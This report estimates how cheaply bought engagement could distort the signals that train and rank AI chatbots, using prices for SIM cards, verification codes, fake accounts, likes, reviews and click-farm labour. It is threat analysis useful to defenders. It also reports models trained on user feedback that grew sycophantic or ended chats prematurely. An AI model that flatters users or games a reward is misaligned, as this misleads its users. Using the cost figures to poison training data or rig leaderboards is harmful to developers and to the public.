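# The cost of distorting AI training and ranking signals with bought engagement

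## Which crowd ratings shape AI models, and how?

Companies that build chatbots and other AI models use ratings from large numbers of people to decide how a model should answer and which version to release. Some raters are contractors. Many are members of the public who click a button while using a product, and a developer can treat each click as evidence of what people want from a model. Likes on social networks are similar clicks, and sellers offer them in bulk for a fraction of a cent each. The cost of buying enough false ratings to change a model or its place in a ranking depends first on which ratings developers use and how a single click feeds into training or rankings.

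Crowd signals are ratings, votes or counts from many people, used to train, select or rank AI models. There are four main kinds. A thumbs rating is a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one chatbot response. An arena vote is a visitor's choice of the better of two responses on a website that hides which models wrote them. A paid rating is a judgment of a response by someone who does this as a job. Public popularity counts, such as upvotes on a forum post or stars on a software project, come from people who may not be thinking about AI.

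### From a thumb to a new model

A thumbs rating can affect a chatbot through the training that follows its first training on a large body of text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models. Then it gives the model a prompt, lets it write responses and rates them with several reward signals, which are scores used to train the model to produce some responses more often than others. If two answers to a question about a dripping tap score 0.8 and 0.3, the update makes answers like the first more likely. This is called preference training when the scores come from what people rated higher. OpenAI combines scores for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among others, and the weight it gives each one shapes the resulting model.

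People cannot score every answer a model writes in training, so developers train a second model to predict the scores people would give. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with heart reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and pick a heart emoji, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. Meta trained a small language model on a million replies from live traffic, chosen so that a tenth of them had hearts, to estimate the chance that a reply would earn a heart. That estimate became a reward signal for a larger model, alongside one for helpfulness and one for safety, both of which drew on the judgements of paid annotators.

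The team then ran an A/B test, in which a developer shows different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. One version was trained without hearts, one with a small weight on them and one with a larger weight, and each answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and by 28% with the larger one. Those percentages are based on few clicks. At a base rate of one heart per thousand prompts, the small weight added about 97 hearts per million prompts and the larger one about 280.

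A hundred bought hearts would not necessarily swing such a test. Random assignment would scatter the fake accounts across all the versions, and their clicks would mostly cancel out unless the buyer could tell the versions apart. The training data has no such protection. Han and colleagues tried to filter out examples that taught the model to avoid justified refusals, but they saw little benefit and left the data largely unfiltered, relying on the separate safety signal to compensate. They also found that the heart estimate predicted real heart rates across ten earlier model versions with a correlation of 0.95, and they recommend using it, along with other checks, to decide which models to release. A heart can therefore affect both a model's training and the decision to release it.

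OpenAI has also used thumbs ratings both to evaluate models and to train them. Before a launch, after automated tests, expert trials and safety checks, it runs a small A/B test and judges the results by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It used thumbs ratings as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users excessively.

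Some developers use people's behavior as a training signal instead of a rating button. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on what users do after the model responds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user sessions, turns them into reward signals, and then updates, tests and deploys the model. Their A/B test tracked whether the model's edits stayed in the user's code and whether the user sent an annoyed follow-up. These signals are harder to fake than a click because the account has to look like a programmer at work, and the real sessions in each cycle would dilute a small number of fake ones. But a five-hour cycle leaves little time to notice a strange pattern before the next version goes out.

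### From a vote to a leaderboard

Votes on arena sites feed public leaderboards. The best-known site is Arena, formerly LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the official ranking only if visitors cast them while the names were hidden, and visitors may vote as often as they like. The site uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into one score per model, then ranks the models by score. If model A beats model B in 600 of 1,000 contests, and B beats C by the same margin, A ranks first and C last, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

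A model can appear on Arena's leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes, though it typically needs more, according to the rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The same rules let a developer enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names. Arena reports the scores to the developer privately and shares conversation data to help it improve the model. Votes can therefore influence which version the developer releases, as well as how that version ranks. LMArena has written that its visitors' preferences have changed how developers train models and which ones they release. This is plausible, but the company sells evaluation services to those developers and has an incentive to stress its influence.

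Arena has also widened the range of clicks it counts. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rankings have included votes from ordinary one-to-one chats since May 2026, and the site converts a tenth of these chats into contests between two models. In June it added a leaderboard for AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks), which draws on behaviour such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval as well as votes.

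### Who can contribute, and who checks

Paid raters are a separate source of feedback. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers, human reviewers judge whether the Gemini chatbot's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists human trainers among the company's sources of training data but doesn't describe how the company vets them.

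Popularity counts shape models indirectly, by influencing which data they are trained on. A developer looking for good programming examples might keep only software projects with more than a certain number of stars, assuming that popular code is better than average. Anyone who can add stars to a project can then help get its code into the training data.

| Signal | Who can contribute | What identity check applies | What it decides |
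|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | Users of the chatbot | The service's own login; Google also allows people to use Gemini signed out | Reward signals and A/B tests before launch |
| Arena vote | Any visitor | Arena does not list text contests among the features that need a login; an account takes a Google login or a non-temporary email address | Public rank, and private scores for unreleased models |
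| Paid rater's judgement | People whom a developer or its contractor hires | The employer's own vetting, which OpenAI and Google do not describe in these documents | Reward signals for helpfulness and safety; improved responses to learn from |
| Popularity count | Users of the site that hosts the content | Whatever that site asks for at registration | Potentially, which text or code a model trains on |

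An employer has to hire and pay its raters, so it learns more about them than Arena learns about a passing visitor. An AI developer that uses popularity counts doesn't check the people behind them. The counts include any fraud that the forum or code-hosting site failed to catch, even from years before anyone thought of training a model on them.

### What developers say about feedback, and what they leave out

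The large developers all reserve the right to train on feedback, and a rating can override a user's other privacy choices. If a ChatGPT user opts out of training but then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google has a similar exception. If someone turns off the setting that saves Gemini activity but then sends feedback, Google also receives context that can include the last 24 hours of chats. Specially trained teams review the feedback and context, and Google may use them to develop its machine-learning technology. When a user gives the Claude chatbot a thumbs rating, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on that feedback, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic applies much the same terms to its commercial customers.

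Because these policies cover the conversation as well as the rating, an attacker who gives a thumbs up or down can also get a long text that they wrote or prompted into the training data.

These policies leave out almost everything an outsider would need to estimate the cost of an attack. None of the three companies gives the number of ratings it collects, the share used in training, their weight against other reward signals, or any limit on how much one account can contribute. The number of ratings may matter most. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in spring 2025, but ten thousand false ratings could still be a noticeable share of those used in training if people rate as rarely as Meta's users gave hearts and only a filtered sample is used. Meta is a partial exception because Han and colleagues published the size of their training set and the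 weights they used, though for an experiment rather than for the system Meta runs today.

European disclosure rules have not made clear which ratings developers use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must disclose whether they trained a model on data from user interactions, but they need only describe the products involved and the types of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, confirms that the company used interactions from its products, including ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but has no separate entry for ratings. It also states that OpenAI filtered web data "for quality and safety", but not whether upvotes or stars count as signs of quality.

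Anthropic says it removes the link between a rating and the user's ID before using the rating, and Google says it disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. This protects privacy, but it also makes it harder for anyone working with the data afterwards to see that a thousand ratings came from one batch of accounts. Any check for that has to happen before the link is removed, and neither company says in these policies whether it makes one.

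### Honest bias and bought distortion

Genuine ratings can also mislead a developer. The Meta models that learned from hearts became more cheerful, but they also said goodbye too much, because users tend to put hearts on farewells. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. That version sometimes tried to end conversations before the user had finished. OpenAI likewise concluded that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. Collecting more ratings does not fix this, because the additional users like flattery too. The remedy is to give other evidence more weight, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

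Bought distortion is a different problem because one payer poses as many users, so the ratings reflect only the payer's preference. If two equally good models split 1,000 honest votes evenly and someone adds 100 votes for one of them from 100 fake accounts that pass for independent people, that model leads 600 to 500. The usual statistical calculations make this worse because they count the 100 votes as separate opinions, which raises the reported confidence in the result. The two problems can look the same in the data, since a surge of approval for fawning answers might come from users who enjoy them or from a customer who paid for it.

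*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed the same weakness in peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share work with no one in charge. Such networks protect themselves by giving the same task to several machines, so that a few bad ones do little harm. That fails if one machine can pretend to be hundreds. Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under the unrealistic assumptions that all participants have similar resources and coordinate closely. A test that takes some effort for each identity slows down an attacker with an ordinary computer, but an attacker with a thousand times the resources can pass it a thousand times.

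A crowd rating relies on the same kind of redundancy, because it assumes that many raters will outweigh a few. AI companies have an advantage over Douceur's networks, because each company registers its own users and could act as the central authority. But they usually verify only that somebody controls an email address, a phone number or an account with another company, and one person can control many of those. As long as a platform counts accounts as people, a payer can pose as a separate rater with each credential they buy, so the price of each extra rater is the price of the cheapest credential the platform accepts.

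## What do fake accounts and likes cost?

The cheapest credential on many websites is a code sent by text message. A new user enters a phone number and types back the code the site sends, which shows that the account is linked to a real phone. One person with one phone can pass this check a few times. A business with thousands of numbers can pass it far more often and sell the codes to anyone who wants accounts. Fake accounts usually start with these codes and then supply likes, followers and comments. Researchers have measured what buyers pay at most stages of this process.

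### From a SIM card to a code

A SIM farm uses machines called SIM boxes to hold phone cards and receive their text messages without phones. In October 2025 police took down a farm in Latvia that supplied numbers to people in more than 80 countries, CyberScoop reported. They seized 1,200 boxes containing 40,000 active cards. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* reports more than 49 million linked accounts. That is over 1,200 accounts for each card seized, although the farm may have used up many other cards before the raid.

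This reuse helps explain why codes are cheap. Anton Dek, who co-led a study of the market, explains in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers earn back the price of the card on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from many smaller services. A code for a smaller service costs the seller almost nothing extra, so its price probably depends more on what buyers will pay than on the cost of supplying it.

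Some sellers use virtual numbers instead of SIM cards. Telephony companies rent these numbers to businesses by the thousand. They cost less than SIM cards, but their metadata often reveals that they are virtual, and many platforms block them. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. Dek attributes much of the difference to whether the numbers were virtual or on physical SIM cards. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts, a 10-cent code that worked 21% of the time would cost 48 cents per verified account, while a 20-cent code that worked 90% of the time would cost 22 cents.

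### What the codes sell for

Nobody had studied the market for codes systematically, so Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a public website that tracks prices daily (*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, *Science*, 2025). They found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the ten largest. Four of these supply the index at any one time, and the others stay in reserve.

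The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index uses a script to collect each vendor's price and stock for every combination of platform and country. It then averages the prices, weighted by stock, so a vendor offering 50,000 codes at 10 cents counts for much more than one offering 500 at a dollar. This weighting suits estimates of what a bulk buyer would pay, but the index records asking prices and vendors' reported stock, not completed sales. At its launch in July 2024, it covered 546 platforms in 198 countries and regions, according to its *Methodology*.

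In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but $0.26 with a US number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards there and to rules that require photo ID to buy them.

A buyer can avoid those prices by choosing a number from another country. Someone can register a Facebook account in one country and use it to post about another, so the price that matters is often the one in the cheapest country. The same would apply to chatbot ratings unless the developer gave less weight to ratings from unexpected places. The cheapest country can change, though. Vendors suspended Russian numbers in September 2025 after Russia banned registrations by third parties. ChinaTechNews' *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile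 phone* (2026) reports that British numbers were still available a year later, even though the UK had passed a law against SIM farms.

Prices differ less between most platforms than between countries. A verification code cost a global average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 for Amazon. Codes for messaging apps cost more, at $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The gap was wider for US numbers, with a code costing about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, suggested that messaging apps may vet users more strictly.

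Demand also affects prices. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to a visible phone number, so someone trying to influence voters in a particular country needs local numbers. The researchers found that prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. A high price is therefore only partial evidence that a platform defends itself well.

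OpenAI is the only AI developer among the examples of tracked platforms in the index's methodology, which groups it with cloud infrastructure providers and gives no price. A price for OpenAI verification codes would be a poor guide to the cost of fake ChatGPT ratings, because people generally don't need a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*. They do need one to create their first API key, a credential that lets software call OpenAI's models, and sometimes to use Codex in the desktop app.

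OpenAI also limits each phone number to three verifications, according to its *How many times can I use the same phone number*. Under that rule, the 40,000 cards seized in Latvia could have verified 120,000 accounts, about 0.2% of the 49 million linked to the farm. But the rule applies to API keys, and a person doesn't need one to click thumbs up in ChatGPT.

### From a code to an account

Besides requiring a code, many sites show a CAPTCHA at registration, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Solving services pay people in low-wage regions to complete these puzzles for as little as $1 to $3 per thousand, according to *ProCAPTCHA*, a paper on password security. At that rate, a puzzle adds 0.1 to 0.3 cents to the cost of an account whose code might cost ten cents.

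In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested which platforms let software register accounts without human help. They wrote the report for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia, which has bought fake engagement since 2019 to see how much of it platforms catch. Their software registered accounts on TikTok and YouTube without meeting a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram typically required one, but a solving service could complete it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately. The team could not automate registration on VKontakte, a Russian social network, because it accepts new users only through its mobile app.

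New accounts attract suspicion, so some operators make them look used by having them like posts, add friends and join discussions. Operators call this stage farming. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024), the report on the previous round of the NATO experiment, describes farming but gives no price for it. The main costs are probably time and software.

Finished accounts can cost less than the codes. In late 2025 the NATO team found an average price of 0.8 euro cents for an Instagram account across three markets, about a tenth of the average price of an Instagram code in the Cambridge index. Accounts can be this cheap because not every seller buys codes at the retail price. An operator with its own SIM cards doesn't pay that price, and it can use numbers from the cheapest country. Some small vendors also resell existing accounts.

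The team paid more for accounts with the extra permissions needed to run adverts on Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube than for ordinary accounts, and the gap was widest on YouTube. Account prices also rose on every platform between 2024 and 2025, but the comparison is loose because the NATO reports for 2022 and 2024 used the lowest price on offer, while the 2025 report used an average.

### From an account to a like

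Engagement sellers charge per action, and one account can like many posts for many customers, so a like costs much less than an account. In 2022, €10 bought about 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, according to figures quoted by the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. That is about 0.01 cents per view, 0.1 cents per like and 5 cents per comment. Followers cost about as much as likes. *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay et al., 2023) valued the 1.4 billion fake followers that TikTok removed in one quarter of 2022 at €1.9 million or more, which is about 0.14 cents each.

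Comments cost more because they take more work, either from software that has to write something plausible or from paid workers. But they seem to have become much cheaper. In a test with adverts in 2025, the NATO team paid €121 and received 17,442 comments, or 0.7 cents each. The price was that low partly because sellers delivered more than three times as many comments on Instagram as the team had ordered. They delivered fewer than 1% of the comments ordered on Facebook and none on TikTok.

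Sellers often deliberately deliver more than customers order. Fredheim and colleagues found that sellers increasingly did this to make up for what platforms remove, which gives the customer a kind of guarantee. The number of units ordered is therefore a poor guide to the number a platform has to deal with.

The NATO reports track prices with a standard basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views. At 2022 average prices, comments would make up more than nine tenths of the basket's cost, so changes in its price mostly reflect changes in the price of comments. In 2025 X had the most expensive basket and Bluesky the cheapest. Basket prices fell on Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte and rose slightly on YouTube and Instagram. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues show the amounts only on a chart, where every basket is below €20. On X, the basket became more expensive but views became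 cheaper, and €10 bought 156,000 views.

Payment is the last stage. In 2022 buyers could pay with Visa or Apple Pay, but by 2025 sellers relied mainly on cryptocurrency. The NATO team made ten cryptocurrency payments in one day, worth about $230 in total, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace only four to the seller. The other six went through payment companies that pool many customers' money. Neither the team nor the unit reports what fees this added.

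The traced payments also show that sellers have many small customers. One seller's payment address received 1,307 payments worth about $123,714 in 28 months, an average of $95, which would buy roughly 80,000 likes at the 2022 price. Another address, which the unit linked to a seller probably based in Russia, received $265,261 over 26 months. These totals are minimums, because a seller can use many addresses.

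### What the NATO team bought

For the main experiment, between September and November 2025, the team registered 28 accounts and published 126 non-political posts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, VKontakte and Bluesky. They then ordered fixed packages of engagement from ten providers and received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. They identified 30,011 fake accounts behind this activity. The report gives a total of more than 100,000 units, but these four figures add up to 99,045. The difference is probably followers, which the team also bought but didn't list a number for.

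The price the team paid for this engagement is less clear. The body of the report gives it as €252, but the executive summary gives that figure as the cost of the separate test with adverts. That test cost €130 for the adverts and €121 for comments on them, or €251 in total, so the €252 is almost certainly the cost of the advert test, and the cost of the main purchase is missing.

The ten cryptocurrency payments are the best clue to the missing figure. They were worth about €200, although some of that may have paid for the comments on adverts. The average unit cost 0.20 cents if the main purchase cost €200, or 0.25 cents if it did cost €252, which makes little difference to an order-of-magnitude estimate.

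| Round | Amount spent | Units received | Average price per unit | Engagement left after four weeks | Fake accounts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €168 | 27,309 | 0.62 cents | 93% | 16% |
| 2024 | €58 | 24,258 | 0.24 cents | 86% | 15% |
| 2025 | Unclear; about €200–252 | 99,045 | 0.20–0.25 cents | 72–74% | 50.4% |

The average price barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but comments, the most expensive kind of engagement, rose from about 5% of the units bought to 18%. The team therefore probably got more for its money in 2025 than in 2024.

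Platforms got better at removing fake accounts, but the 50.4% figure is an unweighted average of seven platforms' removal rates, not the share of the 30,011 accounts that disappeared. The rates ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte. The 72–74% figure for remaining engagement is also an unweighted average across platforms. In 2025 the team waited five weeks before checking the accounts, compared with four in earlier rounds, so platforms had an extra week to remove them.

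Reporting fake accounts made less difference. In 2025 the team at NATO StratCom COE reported a sample of them, and no platform removed more than a quarter within five days. That was still an improvement on the centre's first experiment, in 2019, when more than 95% of the reported accounts were active three weeks later.

### The price of an account that lasts

Because platforms remove fake accounts, the real price of one that lasts is the list price divided by the survival rate, which is the share of accounts still in place after a stated time. For example, 100 X accounts at 1.3 cents each cost €1.30. X removed 82% of the fake accounts in the NATO experiment within five weeks. If it removed these at the same rate, 18 would remain after five weeks, at 7.2 cents each.

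The table below applies the same calculation to all seven platforms. Prices are in euro cents.

| Platform | List price of an account | Accounts removed after five weeks | Price per surviving account | Engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1.0 | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7.2 | 43% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 7.5 | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14.1 | 79% |
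| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 14.9 | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 25.8 | 100% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 1,788 | 70% |

X and TikTok accounts cost about the same per account that survives five weeks, although X accounts are far cheaper to buy. A surviving VKontakte account costs much more, at nearly €18. That figure is sensitive to the share of accounts that VKontakte missed, which was 4%. If it had missed 6%, the price would be about €12.

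These estimates assume that platforms would remove newly bought accounts as quickly as they removed the accounts that delivered likes and comments to the NATO team. Accounts that did something less conspicuous might last longer, but a large campaign might do worse than the team's small orders. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk thought their 2024 purchases had probably gone unnoticed because there were so few.

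To have 1,000 likes left on X after four weeks, at the average removal rate, a buyer would need about 2,300, which would cost €2.30 instead of €1 at the 2022 price. On Bluesky, where all the engagement survived, 1,000 would be enough. The type of engagement affected the cost much more than removals did, as a comment cost about fifty times as much as a like in 2022.

The NATO report gives two survival rates for TikTok, 68.13% in a table and 83.13% in the text. The matching decimals suggest a typing error. The text groups TikTok with Instagram as one of the weaker performers, which fits the higher figure better, but nothing in the report confirms either one. A surviving like on TikTok therefore costs 1.47 times the list price at the lower rate, or 1.20 times at the higher rate.

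VKontakte deleted 96% of the fake accounts, but 70% of the engagement stayed up. Fredheim and colleagues argue that when platforms remove accounts, sellers must replace them and eventually pass on the cost, so rising prices are a sign of effective enforcement. X fits this argument, since it removed the most engagement and had the most expensive basket. VKontakte fits less well. The price of its accounts rose sharply in 2025, yet its basket became cheaper, perhaps because sellers could still deliver likes that stayed up after the accounts were deleted.

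### Why a like is not an AI rating

No seller is known to quote a price for a thumbs rating or an arena vote. The prices above are for inputs an attacker might need, and turning those inputs into ratings or votes could be cheap or expensive.

Rating a chatbot's response is closer in effort to writing a comment than to liking a post. A like takes one click on a post that the customer has chosen. To rate a response, the account's operator has to open the service, write a prompt and wait for the answer. An arena voter must also work out which of two unnamed models the customer wants to help.

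Thumbs ratings would also be hard to sell, because buyers couldn't check that they had been delivered. Someone who buys 1,000 likes can watch the counter and complain if it stops at 400, but only the developer can see how many thumbs ratings a model has received. An attacker might therefore prefer to buy accounts and do the rating themselves, in which case the price of an account matters more than the price of a like.

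How long an account needs to last depends on the signal. A bought like is useful only while people can see it, but a rating needs to last only until a developer copies it into a training set. With a training cycle as short as Cursor's, an account banned the next day could already have affected the model. Anthropic unlinks ratings from user IDs, so it could find it difficult to remove ratings from accounts it bans later. For signals like these, the list price may be a better guide to an attacker's costs than the price per surviving account. But an attacker who wanted to rate responses every week for months would need accounts that last.

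Social networks' removal rates are also a poor guide to how quickly an AI company would catch the same accounts, and the large AI developers have not published comparable figures. The closest match between the two markets is probably the Google account, which everyone with a YouTube account has and which also works as a login on Arena. A YouTube account cost 6.7 cents in late 2025, or 14.9 cents if it had to last five weeks on YouTube.

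## What do fake reviews and click farms cost?

A fake product review takes more work than a like because somebody has to write it, so the effort is closer to that of rating a chatbot. In recent lawsuits Amazon has accused brokers of charging $25 to $60 or more per review, tens of thousands of times the price of a like. But much of what a seller spends on a review pays for the product, which the reviewer buys because a review on Amazon looks more trustworthy if the account has bought the item. Rating a chatbot doesn't require a purchase.

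### How sellers recruit reviewers

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio had research assistants search Facebook groups where Amazon sellers look for reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants found about 1,500 products on offer. About 23 of these groups were active on an average day in 2020. Each had some 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day, although many sellers and reviewers probably used several groups. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones quickly replaced them.

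A seller posts a picture of the product. The reviewer buys it at the normal price, leaves a five-star review and gets a refund through PayPal. Amazon marks the review as a "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer did buy the product. The free product is usually the only payment, but for about 15% of products the seller added cash, $6.24 on average and never more than $15. Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States who had already written other reviews, so a new account registered with a ten-cent phone code would not have qualified.

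Reviewers are easy to find. In the interviews behind *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), three-quarters of reviewers said they first heard of the trade through targeted Facebook adverts for free products. The reviewers interviewed belonged to six groups on average. The trade has continued despite several rounds of lawsuits. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who still recruit through Facebook and pay in free products or commissions, and websites that coordinate people or bots to do the same work.

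### What one review costs the seller

Most of the refund comes back to the seller as revenue from the sale. He and colleagues therefore count only what the seller loses along the way:

cost = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission) + any cash for the reviewer

For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, a fake review costs the seller about $19, assuming sales tax of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and an Amazon commission of 8%. The seller pays the reviewer $27.37 and receives $23 from Amazon, losing $4.37, and also gives up the $15 product.

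The seller makes $8 on an ordinary sale of this product, so the review pays for itself if it leads to 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the review would have to lead to 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price.

An AI rating has no production cost, sales tax or commission to Amazon. Only the formula's cash payment to the reviewer applies to AI ratings, and most sellers paid reviewers no cash.

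### What happened to ratings and sales

After sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, weekly average ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20, though some of those units went to the paid reviewers. Ratings began to fall back after two weeks. The products' higher position in Amazon's search results lasted longer and had not substantially reversed two months after recruiting stopped.

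Many sellers also cut prices and bought more adverts at the same time, so these changes do not isolate the effect of the reviews. To get closer to that effect, He and colleagues used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around that date and saw no clear rise in reviews. The researchers compared these products with others whose sellers recruited at other times. On Amazon a lower sales rank means more sales, and the rank of the other products fell by about 31% relative to the 74. The 2021 draft gives 45.5%, but that figure converts the underlying estimate, −0.375 on a logarithmic scale, with the wrong sign.

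Once sellers stopped buying fake reviews, sales declined and average ratings fell below their level before the campaign, as real customers left more one-star reviews. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, one-star ratings made up more than a fifth of the total two months later. A leaderboard has some of the same protection because honest votes keep arriving after an attacker stops paying, but a finished training set gets no new data to offset the fake votes.

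Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products. If it deleted the bought ones at the same rate, a seller who paid $19 per review effectively paid about $34 for each one that survived. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, so many sellers had probably already benefited from the reviews by the time Amazon deleted them.

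### What brokers charge

Sellers who don't want to recruit reviewers themselves can buy reviews from a broker. The UK consumer group Which? posed as an Amazon seller to collect prices for *How a thriving fake review industry is gaming Amazon Marketplace* (2021). One broker charged about £13 for a single review and £8,000 for a thousand, or £8 each.

The prices in Amazon's lawsuits are higher. In 2023 Amazon sued one broker that charged $45 per review and another that charged $99 to $110 plus the cost of the product. In a later complaint reported by Legal Dive, the price was $60 for one review or about $54 each for 50. The newest prices come from a 2026 lawsuit over two websites. According to beBOLD News' *Amazon Exposes Paid Review Pricing in New Lawsuit*, a post by a marketing agency, the sites charged $30 for a verified review, or $25 each for orders of more than 100. ABA Journal's *Amazon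 sues review-selling websites, alleging fake online reviews* confirms what the sites allegedly sold and reports that they are now inactive, but gives no prices.

These figures are not reliable evidence of a trend, because they are asking prices from different brokers and it is often unclear whether the product costs extra.

The 2026 price list is more useful for comparing types of engagement. A star rating without any text started at $18, a product question and answer cost $7, and a "helpful" vote on someone else's review cost as little as 55 cents in bulk. A helpful vote cost about 550 times as much as a like on social media. Labour cannot explain the difference, because each takes a single click, as a thumbs rating does. The need for an Amazon account might explain it, since 55 cents would cover the 12-cent code for a new account and leave most of the money for the broker. If so, the price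 of a thumbs rating could depend heavily on whether an attacker needs a new account for each one.

Fake reviews are cheaper on sites that don't require a purchase. In *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, an investigation probably from 2022, the consumer group Which? invented a business and bought five-star reviews for it, at prices starting from £4. Eleven reviews appeared on Facebook in one day, 19 on Google within a week and 19 on Trustpilot over three weeks. The Trustpilot reviews gave the business a score of 4.6, compared with an average of 3.6 for its category.

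The broker claimed to have created nearly 16,000 reviews for 570 customers, an average of 28 each. It kept costs down by reusing accounts. Which? found that the same 19 Facebook profiles had reviewed 168 other businesses. Reusing accounts also made the profiles easier to trace, but Facebook at first removed only 18 of the 29 that Which? reported.

Attacking a competitor costs more where reviewers have to buy the product. A seller who pays for a bad review of a rival's $25 gadget loses the full $25, because the revenue goes to the rival. He et al. therefore expected few fake negative reviews on Amazon. Some brokers sell them anyway, according to Amazon's *Second joint lawsuit with Better Business Bureau targets fake review brokers*, which describes a 2025 case. Chatbots and arenas don't have this obstacle, since a thumbs-down is as easy to give as a thumbs-up.

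### Click farms and the price of a judgement

A click farm splits an order for engagement into many small tasks. In some farms, workers do each task by hand on a phone or computer. In others, racks of phones stay logged in to different accounts while software taps the screens, and a few people replace blocked accounts and SIM cards. Part of this work can need little labour. The SIM farm that police raided in Latvia, for example, received verification codes without using any phones.

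Racks of phones work well for faking likes because every account does the same thing to the same post. Judgements of AI responses depend on what the responses say, so a worker or a language model has to read them.

CAPTCHA-solving rates give a rough idea of what the lowest-paid workers earn. At the lowest rates, $1 to $3 per thousand puzzles, a worker who solves one every ten seconds earns between 36 cents and $1.08 an hour.

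The labour cost of an AI rating is likewise the hourly wage multiplied by the number of seconds the task takes, divided by 3,600. In the table below, $1 an hour is close to the top of the CAPTCHA range. The higher wages are assumptions that allow for workers who read the language well, time between tasks and the operator's profit.

| Time per judgement | Judgements per hour | At $1 an hour | At $3 an hour | At $10 an hour |
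|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | 0.3 cents | 0.8 cents | 2.8 cents |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 0.8 cents | 2.5 cents | 8.3 cents |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 3.3 cents | 10 cents | 33 cents |

A worker can click a button in ten seconds without reading anything. Two minutes is enough to write a prompt, wait for two answers, read them and choose one. An attacker who wants a thumbs-up on every response pays for about ten seconds of work each time, but one who wants to reward only certain kinds of answer also has to pay workers to read the responses.

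The attacker also has to pay for accounts. A Google account costs about 7 cents, so an attacker who uses it for only one judgement pays more for the account than for two minutes of work at $1 an hour. Using it for 20 judgements lowers the account cost to about a third of a cent each.

### What language models did to the price of text

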